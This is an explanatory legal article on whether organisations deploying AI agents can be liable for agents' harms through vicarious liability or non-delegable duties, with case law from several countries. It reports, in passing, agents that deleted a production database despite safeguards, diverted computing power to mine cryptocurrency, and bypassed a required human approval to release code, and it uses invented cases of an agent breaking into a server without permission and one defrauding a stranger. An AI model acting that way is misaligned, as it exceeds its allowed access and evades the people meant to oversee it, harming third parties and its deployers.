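# Non-delegable duties and the liability of organisations that deploy AI agents

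## What it means to delegate a task and stay liable for it

A non-delegable duty is a legal duty that stays with the person who owes it even when someone else does the work. Under the common law, the largely judge-made law of England, the United States, Australia, Singapore and other countries with English legal roots, a person who hires a competent outside firm is not usually liable for that firm's carelessness. Non-delegable duties are exceptions to this rule. Organisations now also delegate work to AI agents, programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out tasks over several steps with little or no human approval between steps. When an agent harms someone, the organisation that deployed it may want to argue, as people do about their contractors, that it chose carefully and had no control over the rest.

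A dispute between neighbours in Singapore shows how that argument can succeed. In 2010 the new owners of a house on a slope hired a licensed builder, Esthetix, to demolish it and build another. In September 2011 debris from the demolition hit the boundary wall and bounced into the property below, where it broke windowpanes and air-conditioning units. A judge found the builder negligent and put the cost of repairs at S$136,796. The neighbours also pursued the owners, apparently because Esthetix was in financial trouble, but lost on every ground in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Ng Huat Seng and another v Munib Mohammad Madni and another* (2017). The court held that the owners were not liable for the builder's negligence as an employer would be for an employee's, and that they had taken reasonable care in choosing the builder. It also held that ordinary demolition was not dangerous enough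 to make them liable for the negligence of whoever carried it out.

If an AI agent takes the builder's place and works the machinery by itself, the neighbours cannot sue the agent, since software is not a legal person and owns nothing. They have to claim against either the owners who set it to work or the company that made it.

### What a claimant has to prove

Companies that make, sell and use AI can divide the risk among themselves by contract. Ordinarily, though, a contract binds only the parties to it, and the neighbour hit by falling masonry is not a party. For people in that position, the main route to compensation is the tort of negligence (a tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, that causes someone loss or harm). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, took this view in its non-binding Legal Statement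 on Liability for AI Harms of July 2026. *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* (Whittaker, 2026) summarises the statement, which Whittaker helped to prepare as a member of the Taskforce's expert group.

Negligence is the breach of a duty to take reasonable care. Its elements vary little between common law countries. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) lists them in *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper drawn from a working group of more than 20 members of the country's legal community.

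The claimant must first show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Singapore's courts ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen the harm and whether the parties' relationship was close enough, and then whether any policy reason counts against a duty. The claimant must next show breach, meaning that the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of a reasonable person in the same position. Courts judge doctors, lawyers and other professionals by what competent members of their profession ordinarily do.

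The breach must also have caused the loss. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened but for the breach, and failing it can defeat a claim by itself. In the demolition case, the High Court found that the owners would have hired Esthetix even if they had made every check their neighbours thought they should have made, because they would have found nothing against it. Any carelessness in choosing Esthetix therefore made no difference. English courts sometimes relax the test and accept that a defendant "materially contributed" to the damage.

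Last, the loss must not be too remote, which means it must be of a kind that was reasonably foreseeable. The exact way it came about generally does not matter. If a builder ought to have foreseen that masonry might break the windows next door, the damage is not too remote just because the masonry ricocheted into them.

All of this is liability for fault. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it causes whether or not anyone was careless. The old common law example is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which water burst from a reservoir and flooded a neighbouring mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although the escape was due to an independent contractor's work. A non-delegable duty of care falls between the two. The person who owes it can be liable without having been careless, but normally only if someone they entrusted with the work was careless.

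### Employees, contractors and the exceptions

People are normally liable in tort only for their own wrongs. Lord Sumption, giving the main judgment in the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), recognised vicarious liability as the only true exception at common law. It makes a defendant who has done nothing wrong liable for a wrong committed by someone else, usually an employee. Courts have extended it to relationships that closely resemble employment, but never to people truly in business for themselves. Some lawyers wondered whether later decisions had eroded that limit. *Vicarious Liability for the Torts of an Independent Contractor* (Redmond and Cross, 2020) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously kept the limit in a case that year against Barclays Bank.

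An independent contractor is someone hired to produce a result who controls how to produce it. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Independent Contractor*, a model jury instruction for a group of western US states, the test is whether the hirer controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. In Singapore, the trial judge noticed that Esthetix picked its own subcontractors, signed contracts with them in its own name and charged the owners sales tax, which all suggested that it was a separate business working for itself.

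The rule can be hard on an injured person. In *Deitrich v Binghamton Road Electric, LLC* (2026), decided by the New York Appellate Division, a dealer in prefabricated sheds had hired a haulage company to deliver a 14-by-20-foot shed. As the load passed through roadworks, its side struck a construction worker and severely injured him. The court dismissed his claim against the dealer by four votes to one. It said vicarious liability rests partly on the employer's opportunity to control the wrongdoer and partly on a policy of spreading losses, and it found nothing about hauling a wide load that justified an exception to the ordinary contractor rule. The danger came from the driver's alleged failure to watch the road, which is a risk with any driver.

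The dissenting judge in New York explained the exceptions to the contractor rule by quoting an earlier decision in which the state's highest court said that "the privilege to farm out work has its limits", and that those limits depend on how grave the public policies at stake are. The Indiana Supreme Court gave a more specific reason for Indiana's five exceptions in *PSI Energy Inc. v. William Lee Roberts, Jr. and Beverly Roberts* (2005). A principal, the person or organisation for whom someone else does a task, should not be able to escape responsibility for certain activities simply by hiring them out. This reasoning assumes that the principal is best placed to identify the risks, reduce them and deal with their consequences.

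The Indiana case casts doubt on that assumption. William Roberts had spent decades installing asbestos insulation, much of it at a power company's plants, and developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. His employer was the largest insulation contractor in the country. The power company argued that it knew no more about the dangers than the specialist it had hired, and the court thought this argument had considerable force. Making a principal monitor such a contractor, it said, would add cost "for minimal benefit". The court refused to hold the power company liable for the contractor's negligence, but it upheld the award because enough evidence showed that the company had failed in its own duties as the owner of the premises. Much of the argument about AI agents involves the same disagreement over who is in a position to manage the risk.

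### AI agents, developers and deployers

There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. IMDA's working group identified the features that bear on liability: how far the system runs without human intervention, whether it makes its own plan and changes it when a step fails, and whether it can act through tools such as a web browser or a company database. A chatbot drafts a message for a person to send, while an agent can also send it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) calls the older language models "copilots" and agents "autopilots". Companies already use agents to write code and serve customers, with occasional mishaps. IMDA cites a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite safeguards, and another agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

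The word "agent" can mislead here, because an AI agent is an agent only in the computer scientist's sense. In law, an agent is a person who has agreed to act on a principal's behalf and under the principal's control. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that both sides must agree to the relationship and that current AI systems cannot do so.

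Each agent comes from a chain of companies, in which one may train the underlying model, another supply the tools, and a third assemble the product. Here "developer" covers both the company that trains the model and the company that builds the agent, and "deployer" means the organisation that uses the agent for its own purposes. One company can be both developer and deployer. Knowledge of the risk is usually split between them. IMDA's group thought that the model's developer can shape its underlying behaviour but has little idea how customers will eventually use it, while those further down the chain know the use better but can do less about the behaviour. A deployer is therefore in a weaker position than the Indiana power company in one respect. It has hired no specialist who can be expected to look at the site and decide what precautions the job needs, so it has to think of any that the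 developer did not build in.

### Degrees of supervision

"Unsupervised" covers several arrangements. In the strictest, a person approves each step before the agent takes it. This gives the most chances to stop a mistake but takes the most time. IMDA's group accepted that meaningful human involvement becomes harder to maintain as agents get faster and their work more complex.

A looser arrangement is to let the agent do the whole task and have a person approve the result. This catches a bad result but can easily miss a bad method, because a document looks the same whether the agent got it from a shared folder or by breaking into somebody's computer.

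Sampling is a still looser form of review, in which people check some of the agent's actions afterwards. IMDA gives a related example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. The company could protect itself by negotiating a right to cancel any purchase within the week. Later review works tolerably well there because a purchase can be undone, but many other things an agent might do can't be. The loosest arrangement has no review at all, and people learn of a mistake when somebody complains.

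A deployer can let an agent take routine, low-risk actions on its own and require human authorisation for more serious ones, which IMDA's paper describes as graduated oversight. But requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone gives it before the agent acts. The working group heard of an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's software and needed the release authorised by the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

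### What "offloading responsibility" can mean

People who ask whether a deployer can offload responsibility onto an AI agent may mean different things. They may be asking whether the organisation can escape the duty, so that it owes the injured person nothing over how the work is done. The Singapore homeowners were in that position. They had to take reasonable care in choosing a builder, and once they had done so, they were not responsible for how the builder did the work.

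They may instead mean escaping liability for breach, where the duty exists and has not been met but the injured person still cannot recover from the organisation, for instance because he or she agreed to a valid term excluding the claim. Such terms do not ordinarily bind people who did not agree to them, and legislation restricts them in some places, including Singapore. The distinction between escaping a duty and escaping liability is not always clear. IMDA's group noted that a disclaimer may affect whether a duty arose at all, or how far it extended.

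Many businesses care most about avoiding the final cost. To do so, an organisation pays the injured person and then recovers some or all of the money from someone else. It may hold an indemnity, which is another party's promise to cover the loss, or it may claim contribution, which is a right to make another wrongdoer bear a share. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's commentary on medical negligence, describes both routes for an English hospital trust that is liable for harm involving AI. The trust may recover from the developer under its purchase contract, if it negotiated a robust indemnity, or under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

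Lord Blackburn drew this distinction in an 1881 case about a building that lost its support when a contractor worked on the land next door. He explained that a person under such a duty may hire a contractor to perform it and "stipulate for an indemnity", but cannot "relieve himself from liability to those injured by the failure". The difference between liability and final cost matters when the contractor cannot pay, because liability to the injured person determines who bears that risk. If the Singapore owners had been liable along with Esthetix, their neighbours could have collected from them, and the owners would have had to recover the money from a builder that might not have been able to pay.

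### Three test cases

The three invented cases below make the doctrines easier to compare. In each, an outside developer supplied the agent, and nobody at the deployer reviewed its actions before the harm occurred. The cases differ in the type of harm, how dangerous the work is, and whether the deployer had an earlier relationship with the injured person.

In the hospital case, an agent reads scans and decides which patients can go home. The hospital discharges them without any clinician looking at the scan or the decision. The agent misses a tumour on one patient's scan, and the patient goes home untreated.

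The server case adapts a hypothetical from IMDA's paper, in which a consumer's personal assistant agent needs a document to sign her up for a popular class. Here the user is a firm, which has instructed its office agent to ask permission before any sensitive or high-impact action. An employee tells the agent to fetch a file stored with an outside cloud provider. The provider's service is down for maintenance, and the agent breaks into the server without asking anyone, even though the server has industry-standard security. The intrusion prolongs the outage and costs the provider money. It also exposes strangers' documents, and some of those strangers later lose money to identity thieves.

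In the chlorine case, a chemical company lets an agent run the chlorine storage at one of its plants. The agent reads the sensors and works the valves, with no operator watching. It opens a valve, and gas drifts over the nearby town and injures residents.

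## Vicarious liability and the problem that software cannot commit a tort

A defendant is vicariously liable if someone committed a tort, that person stood in the right relationship to the defendant, usually as an employee, and the tort fell within the scope of that relationship. The third condition roughly means that the employee was doing the job at the time, however badly. When a hospital's radiologist carelessly misses a tumour on a scan, the patient can satisfy all three conditions, and the hospital is liable even if it hired and trained the radiologist with great care.

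If an AI agent reads the scan instead, the vicarious liability claim fails because nobody has committed a tort. The agent may make the same mistake the radiologist would have made, but only a legal person can owe the patient a duty of care or breach one.

According to *AI and liability* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce reasoned in its Legal Statement that a party can be vicariously liable only for the actions of another legal person who is itself liable for the harm. The Taskforce had reached the same conclusion in its draft and kept it after a public consultation.

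The American Law Institute had come to much the same view in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law. Its commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, incapable of being a principal or an agent. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the consequences for the user are the same as if any other tool had failed. The drafters qualified this view with the words "at present". Colligan Law, a US firm, describes the instrument view as belonging to the past and sees courts becoming willing to hold AI developers and operators directly liable, although direct liability does not depend on treating the software as an employee.

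Under the instrument view, deployers cannot blame the tool, but a claimant who relies on negligence has to show that a person used it carelessly.

### When a careless employee supplies the tort

That person may be one of the deployer's own staff. In *You could be liable for not using AI*, Mandagere (2026) summarises the Taskforce's view that an organisation can be vicariously liable for AI harm if someone else's negligence caused it. Suppose a hospital technician notices that the agent has received the wrong patient's scan and lets it carry on. The technician has committed the tort and the agent is only the means of harm, so the hospital is vicariously liable for the technician in the ordinary way.

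Vicarious liability becomes less useful to injured people as organisations automate more of their work, because fewer employees are left who could have been careless. Somebody still chose the agent, set its permissions and decided that nobody would check its work, and any of those decisions might have been negligent. But the injured person then has to prove fault in a decision made months earlier, when the obvious mistake was the agent's. If vicarious liability were the only basis for a claim, a hospital could reduce its liability by replacing its radiologists with an agent, without making its patients any safer.

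### Arguments for treating the agent like an employee

Several scholars would close this gap by applying vicarious liability to AI agents by analogy. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, relies on *respondeat superior*, the usual American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Someone who entrusts risky work to a subordinate should in fairness answer for the resulting harm, and is usually better able to pay for it or insure against it. Liability also encourages employers to select, train and monitor subordinates more carefully. The doctrine also protects victims when the subordinate has no money, a reason Lior thinks is especially strong for AI because it never has any.

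On this account, the principal is whoever is most capable of affecting what the agent does through monitoring, supervision and guidance. Early in an agent's development that will often be the developer, and later it will more often be the organisation operating it. If there are several principals, the victim can recover the full sum from any of them. Lior counts the actual level of supervision among the relevant factors, so a deployer that never supervised its agent could argue that the developer was the real principal. Courts could avoid rewarding such neglect by looking at the control the deployer could have exercised.

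In *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, Huberman (2021) points out that negligence law connects one person's wrongful act to another person's loss. If a machine that learns causes harm that nobody could have foreseen, there may be no such act. The law then treats the harm like a natural event, and the victim bears the loss. Huberman proposes a new legal category for such machines, "pure legal agents without legal personhood". A machine could then act wrongfully on its deployer's behalf without becoming a person in law, and the deployer would be liable for tortious harm it caused in the course of its deployment. He had in mind machines with a physical form, such as self-driving cars and surgical robots, so the theory would need to be extended somewhat to cover an agent that only handles files.

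An expert group set up by the European Commission made a similar recommendation in 2019. It proposed that an operator using autonomous technology in place of a human helper should be as liable for the machine as it would be for the helper. Liability would still vary between countries because their rules on liability for helpers differ. A German employer can escape liability in tort by proving that it chose and supervised its helper carefully, while a French employer cannot. The EU has not enacted the recommendation. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive that took a different approach, then dropped it.

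The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposes a "labor model" for corporations. According to the NYU Journal of Law & Business, the model would treat an algorithm as a corporation's employee if the corporation has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. A deployer that buys an agent from a developer clearly benefits from it, but may dispute how much control it has over the agent.

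All of these proposals would change the law, and some courts have been reluctant to extend vicarious liability even to new categories of people. In *Bird v DP* (2024) the High Court of Australia refused to hold a Catholic diocese vicariously liable for a priest's abuse of a child, because the priest was not an employee. The same court seems unlikely to extend the doctrine to software.

### Acts outside the agent's job

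The most detailed criticism is in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article that defends negligence as the main basis of AI liability. He writes about the developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many agents run. Some of his objections also apply to deployers, but others are much weaker against them.

One problem with vicarious liability concerns the scope of the agent's job. Suppose a user sends an agent to buy party supplies online, and along the way it defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. Under the Restatement, an employee acts outside the scope of employment when pursuing an independent course of conduct that is not meant to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan thinks only a very strained reading would bring this fraud within the agent's job. The UK Supreme Court drew a similar line in 2020, when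 it held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not vicariously liable for an employee who had leaked colleagues' payroll data out of a grudge against the company.

Lior argues that AI agents cannot act outside their jobs in this way, because everything they do comes from purposes people built into them, even when the result is not what those people wanted. That seems too strong. IMDA gives the example of an agent that began diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency, and the mining does not look like part of the agent's job.

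This objection applies to deployers as much as to developers. Courts could meet it by making deployers liable for everything their agents do, but that would be closer to strict liability for software than to an employer's liability for staff. There is still a case for going that far, because someone harmed by an employee pursuing his own business can at least sue the employee, while someone harmed by an AI agent cannot sue the software.

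Developers also lose control of open models, which anyone can download and run. Ramakrishnan argues that a model run by someone else no longer acts on the developer's behalf. He compares the developer to a charity that gives a young man job training. The charity is not the young man's principal when he later commits a tort while working for somebody else. A deployer resembles the later employer, so the comparison supports holding the deployer liable.

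His broader complaint is that vicarious liability makes the court ask whether the model behaved reasonably, when it should ask whether the company did. Suppose a model wrongly tells a user that a poisonous mushroom is edible because it relied on a database the developer had attached. If the model had good reason to trust the database, it was not "negligent", and the developer escapes vicarious liability even if it was careless about the database. A hospital that connects its agent to out-of-date patient records could escape in the same way. But this shows only that vicarious liability cannot replace negligence, and employers already face both kinds of claim for their human staff.

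Ramakrishnan replies that having both would distort how developers spend money on safety. A developer worried about misuse of a dangerous capability could train the model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could verify users' identities before giving them access. If the developer is vicariously liable for the model's carelessness, it has some reason to prefer the training, even where identity checks would prevent at least as much harm.

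Deployers have a similar choice between buying a more careful agent and paying someone to check its work. The deployer is liable if a reviewer misses one of the agent's careless mistakes, but with a more careful agent, some of the remaining accidents will involve no carelessness, and the deployer will not be vicariously liable for those. The same distortion therefore arises here too, though it is probably weaker, because a reviewer who catches a mistake also prevents the claim.

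### How careful an agent has to be

If an AI agent does something that would be an intentional tort if a human did it, identifying the wrong may not be hard. Ramakrishnan thinks that an agent able to pursue ends in service of its goals has intentions in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious, and rejects Ayres and Balkin's (2024) doubts about this. Ayres and Balkin reach a similar result on different grounds. They argue that people who use AI should be responsible for the harm when its risks materialise, much as principals are responsible for what agents do on their behalf.

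Carelessness is harder to judge because a model may produce a diagnosis with no reasoning that a court could examine, whereas a person who misreads a scan may have hurried or ignored a warning sign. One way round this is to call an agent negligent if it performs worse than a statistical standard, such as the error rate of careful doctors. Ramakrishnan calls the difficulty of choosing that standard the baseline problem.

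He gives the example of a diagnostic model that nearly all competent doctors come to use. If a court compares the model's error rate with theirs, it is comparing the model with itself, and can never find it negligent. General-purpose models create another difficulty. If an AI assistant that runs a whole house malfunctions and burns it down, there is no obvious group of humans to compare it with. To compare it with other AI systems, a court would have to decide whether they should have the same architecture, use the same amount of computing power or work in the same industry, and whether to compare the model alone or the whole system built around it.

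A deployer narrows these choices by giving the agent a particular job. If a hospital uses a general-purpose model to read scans in place of a radiologist, the court can ask what a competent radiologist would have seen on the patient's scan. It can do that without comparing architectures, and it does not need an error rate because courts judge human doctors on the case in front of them. An agent can miss fewer tumours than doctors do overall and still miss one that any doctor would have caught. A court that judged the agent on that scan would find it careless and hold the hospital liable, even though the agent would count as careful if judged on its error rate.

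The analogy is meant to stop a deployer from escaping liability by replacing people, and comparing the agent with a human worker suits that purpose. The comparison works less well where people never did the job, and it will become less useful everywhere as human practice disappears. The EU expert group anticipated part of this problem. It proposed to judge machines by the standard for human helpers until they outperform humans, and after that by comparable technology that the operator could be expected to use. The second standard again raises Ramakrishnan's questions about which systems are comparable, for deployers as well as developers.

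### Losses that negligence does not cover

Ramakrishnan also sees an advantage in vicarious liability because it could provide a remedy for serious wrongs by AI agents that negligence does not cover. Negligence law protects people mainly against physical injury and property damage, and gives much less protection against purely financial loss, severe distress or loss of liberty. He calls this gap the remedial black hole.

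In Ramakrishnan's main example, a user tells an agent to keep an online business profitable, and the agent defrauds an innocent person to do so. The developer may have been careless in releasing the agent, but under the usual rule, a defendant owes no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss unless it has a special relationship with the victim. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender recover in negligence from accountants whose careless audit report it had relied on. He compares the developer to a famous stock trader whose pet parrot escapes and gives out market tips. Someone who loses money by following the tips cannot sue the trader, and ordinary doctrine provides no basis for treating the fraudulent agent differently from the parrot.

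If a human employee commits fraud in the course of the job, the employer is vicariously liable for the fraud itself, so the limits on negligence do not matter. Extending the doctrine to AI agents would therefore fill much of the gap. Ramakrishnan still prefers to reform negligence, partly because other companies may be at fault, such as one that tested the model badly or supplied poor training data, and those companies could not plausibly be called the agent's principal.

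That argument has little force against making deployers liable. The most natural principal in the example is the user whose business benefited from the fraud. He also proposes that developers owe a new duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud and similar wrongs. Such a duty would help the victim sue the developer, but would not by itself make a deployer liable.

### Agency law as a source of ideas

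Other scholars have drawn on agency law, the rules about people who act for others, without treating AI agents as agents in law. Kolt uses it to identify problems with delegating work to an AI agent. The agent may have information that the user lacks, it may have to decide how far its authority extends, and it may not be loyal to the user. Kolt doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at great speed and scale.

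Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, go further and call it a mistake to equate software with human agents. Software cannot consent, and they add that much of agency law works by threatening disloyal agents with penalties, which software does not fear. They worry that treating programs like people could lead to legal personhood for software and shield companies from liability. They would rather use agency law as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, for instance by restricting the interfaces through which an agent can reach other companies' systems.

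Their point about penalties is a good reason not to rely on disciplining the agent. It is a weaker objection to vicarious liability, because that puts financial pressure on the employer. A hospital can respond to the threat of damages whether a person or a program reads its scans.

Desai and Riedl also explain how an agent's authority works when instructions are incomplete. An assistant told to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning probably has authority to pay $150 for a courier, even though cheaper services exist, because a reasonable assistant could believe the boss would accept the cost. No reasonable assistant would think the same instruction allowed a burglary. But an employer's liability in tort extends beyond what it authorised, because an unauthorised act can still fall within the scope of an employee's job if it was a way of doing the employer's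 work.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A US lawsuit about automated hiring can be misread as a ruling that software is a legal agent. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday. Chang (2026) recounts in *Algorithm as Agent* that every company rejected him, often within minutes and before anyone there had opened his file. In February 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers under federal laws against race, age and disability discrimination.

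Workday argued that those laws did not cover it, but in July 2024 the federal district court in northern California let part of the case continue. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing supported the claim that it recruited candidates. But the court accepted that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing applicants. In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin allowed the age claim to go ahead as a nationwide collective action.

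Her order of June 22, 2026 let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act proceed as well, while granting Workday's motion to dismiss in part. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, report that she found a sufficient connection to California because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates the tools there. These rulings did not decide whether the software discriminated against anyone.

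The alleged agent in *Mobley* is Workday, a company that can agree to act for employers, owe legal duties and pay damages, so the court did not have to treat the software as anyone's agent. The claim is also the reverse of vicarious liability, because it seeks to hold Workday liable for work that the employers delegated to it. It may give developers and vendors reason to worry about what deployers delegate to them, but it does not relieve deployers of their own liability.

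### The three cases

In the hospital case, nobody looked at the scan, so the patient cannot point to a clinician who misread it. The employee most likely to have been careless is whoever decided that the agent could send patients home without review. If that decision was negligent towards the patients, the hospital is vicariously liable for it. If it was reasonable on the evidence available at the time, the patient has no claim in vicarious liability, although the Taskforce thinks that a hospital's non-delegable duty would probably help. Under the proposed extension, the court would ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. If so, the hospital would be liable for the agent's mistake even if all its staff had been careful.

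The firm in the server case is not vicariously liable on the facts given, because the employee made an ordinary request for a file and the firm had told the agent to ask before doing anything sensitive. If the employee had seen the agent preparing to break in and had let it continue, the provider might recover for the intrusion. The strangers who lost money to identity thieves would still have trouble claiming for the employee's negligence, since their loss was purely financial.

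If the doctrine were extended to AI agents, courts would treat the agent's break-in like an employee's, and the firm would face claims that it escapes under current law. An employee who broke into the server would probably have committed a trespass against the provider's property, and might also have wronged the strangers by exposing confidential documents. A court could well find the break-in within the scope of the job, because its purpose was to fetch a file the employer wanted. The instruction to ask permission would not necessarily protect the firm, since employers can be liable when staff do an authorised task in a forbidden way.

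In the chlorine case, the residents also need to find a careless human. If a technician carelessly failed to maintain a sensor, or a manager carelessly switched off an alarm, the company would be vicariously liable for that employee's negligence. If the agent opened the valve for no good reason and no employee was at fault, the residents would have no claim under the present doctrine. They would have one under the extension, because a competent operator would have kept the valve shut. But if a faulty sensor gave a reading that would have led a careful operator to open the valve, the extension would not help them, because the agent did nothing that would count as negligence in a human. They would again have to find the person who should have fixed the sensor.

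## What a non-delegable duty is and when the law imposes one

A defendant who breaches a non-delegable duty is liable for its own wrong, whereas vicarious liability makes a defendant liable for someone else's. The name is a little misleading, because people who owe such a duty can nearly always delegate the work, and sometimes must. But if the contractor is careless, they are still in breach, even if they chose a competent one. In the UK Supreme Court's *Woodland* judgment, Lord Sumption described a duty that extends beyond being careful oneself to "procuring the careful performance of work delegated to others".

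### Two drivers with bad brakes

In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), the Supreme Court of California held a driver liable for a crash caused by her mechanic's faulty work. Ramona Rath's brakes failed when a hydraulic hose burst, and she ran into Kathleen Maloney's car, which was stopped at a traffic light. The mechanic who overhauled the brakes three months earlier had fitted the hose badly, so that it rubbed against a front wheel until it gave way. About two weeks before the crash, he had the car back to repair damage from another collision, but he did nothing to the brakes. A mechanic who inspected them would have seen the problem, which an ordinary driver would not have noticed.

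The court accepted that Rath had not been negligent but still held her liable. California's Vehicle Code required working brakes, and the court decided that she could not pass the duty to take reasonable care over them to a mechanic. If she had only needed to choose her mechanic carefully, as the Singapore homeowners only needed to choose their builder carefully, she would have won.

Maloney had also asked the court to make drivers strictly liable for brake failures, but the court refused. Chief Justice Traynor thought most accidents would be more complicated than this one. If one car's brakes fail and the car in front has a broken brake light, it is not obvious who should be strictly liable to whom. Negligence law already had rules for such accidents, and he thought only the legislature could sensibly replace them.

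The same court decided *Clark v. Dziabas* (1968) on the same day. Another driver had run into a stationary car after a brake line burst, this time at a badly soldered spot. Nobody knew who had soldered it or when. The court gave the driver a chance to prove that the defect was there before he bought the car and that no reasonable inspection since then would have found it. If he could prove that, he had not broken his duty, because neither he nor his mechanics had been careless, whereas under strict liability he would still have been liable.

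Vicarious liability would not have helped Maloney either, because Rath's mechanic was an independent contractor. Vicarious liability also requires the worker to have committed a tort against the injured person, whereas under a non-delegable duty the worker's carelessness matters because it puts the defendant in breach. Lord Browne-Wilkinson said in a 1995 House of Lords case about local authorities that a hospital is therefore liable when a staff member's negligence breaches the hospital's own duty to a patient, even if the staff member owed the patient no separate duty.

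### Employers

The best-known English example is the employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. It took its modern form in *Wilsons & Clyde Coal Co Ltd v English* (1938), when employees could not hold their employer vicariously liable for a fellow employee's negligence. The House of Lords avoided that rule by treating safety as the employer's personal duty. Lord Macmillan added that a mine owner without technical qualifications had to leave technical management to someone qualified, but remained responsible for it.

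Lord Wright said the duty did not cover casual negligence by a foreman or workmate, such as a temporary failure to keep a machine in order. The employer had to see that the system was safe, but did not have to guarantee that everyone in it would always be careful.

The employer's non-delegable duty was meant to get around a rule that employers were not vicariously liable when one employee injured another. Parliament abolished that rule in 1948, but the House of Lords later extended the duty. In *McDermid v Nash Dredging* (1987), a young deckhand suffered a serious leg injury when a tug captain moved off before the deckhand had finished with the ropes. The deckhand's employer was liable even though the captain worked for a different company, and reasonably believing the captain to be competent was no defence.

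### The swimming lesson

In July 2000 a ten-year-old girl from a state school in Essex suffered a serious brain injury after getting into difficulties in a public pool, during a class swimming lesson that was part of the national curriculum. She blamed the swimming teacher and the lifeguard, whom the council had engaged through an independent business, Direct Swimming Services. Neither was a council employee, so she could not rely on vicarious liability. The lower courts rejected her claim that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, but the Supreme Court restored the claim in 2013.

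Lord Sumption divided the English cases into two groups and conceded that no single theory explains them. In one group, a contractor does work that is hazardous or likely to become so. He called these cases "large, varied and anomalous" and thought that some of their distinctions between ordinary and extraordinary hazards might need to be reconsidered. He did not pursue them because the case before him concerned teaching children to swim, which is not extra-hazardous.

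In the other category of cases, the duty comes from a relationship that existed before anything went wrong. Lord Sumption identified five features of these cases. The first is that the claimant is a patient or a child, or is especially vulnerable or dependent on the defendant's protection for some other reason. He expected prisoners and care home residents to qualify.

The relationship must also place the claimant in the defendant's custody, charge or care. A court must be able to infer from it that the defendant took on a positive duty to protect the claimant, beyond the general duty not to injure people through carelessness. Such relationships give the defendant some control over the claimant, and a school has a great deal of control over its pupils.

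The claimant also has no say over how the defendant performs the duty, whether personally, through employees or through outsiders. Children do not choose their school's swimming instructor, and their parents generally know nothing about her qualifications.

The defendant must have handed over to someone else a function that is an integral part of what it undertook to do, along with the care of the claimant and the control that goes with that care. Lady Hale, concurring, gave a zookeeper and an ice-cream seller as examples of people who would not meet this requirement. A school that takes its pupils to the zoo does not hand over their care to the zookeeper.

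Last, the contractor must have been negligent in performing the delegated function itself, not in some collateral matter. This condition is met if a swimming teacher hired by a school fails to notice a child in trouble, but probably not if she carelessly reverses her car into the child outside the pool.

On the facts alleged, the girl's case had all five features. The court had not heard evidence about what happened at the pool, so it sent the case back for a judge to decide whether anybody had been careless.

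Lady Hale explained why the result made sense by imagining three girls, each hurt through carelessness during a school swimming lesson. Amelia's parents pay for a private school, which owes her a duty under a contract. Belinda's school employs its own instructors, so her education authority is vicariously liable. Clara's school buys in lessons from an outside firm, and without a non-delegable duty she would be the only one unable to sue her school. All three had to go to school and do as they were told there, and none could choose who taught them to swim.

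Lord Sumption was aware of the cost to public services but thought that schools could bear it. Until fairly recently, their own staff had done most of the work now given to contractors, and the authorities had been vicariously liable for those staff. The duty therefore mostly preserved a claim that pupils would otherwise have lost through outsourcing.

### Providing a service and arranging one

Under *Woodland*, a defendant that had only to arrange a service does not owe a non-delegable duty for how it is carried out. Lord Sumption approved an older decision that a council was not liable for a careless taxi firm that drove children to school, because the council's statutory duty was to arrange and pay for transport, not to provide it. He also approved a decision involving the family of a British soldier in Germany, where the Ministry of Defence had arranged for local hospitals to treat service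 families but had not undertaken to treat them itself.

In *Armes v Nottinghamshire County Council* (2017), the UK Supreme Court applied this distinction to a much harder case. The claimant went into the council's care in 1985, when she was seven. One foster mother beat her, and a foster father in another home sexually abused her. The council had taken reasonable care in choosing and supervising both families. The trial judge found all five *Woodland* features but decided that it would not be fair, just and reasonable to impose a non-delegable duty.

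Lord Reed disagreed with that method, since the five features are meant to identify the cases in which imposing a duty is fair. He reached the same result by asking whether the council had a duty to provide the child's daily care or only to arrange and monitor it. The statute provided that a council would "discharge" its duty to accommodate a child by placing her with foster parents. He took this to mean that the placement performed the duty rather than delegating it. The council still had to approve homes, inspect them and remove children when necessary.

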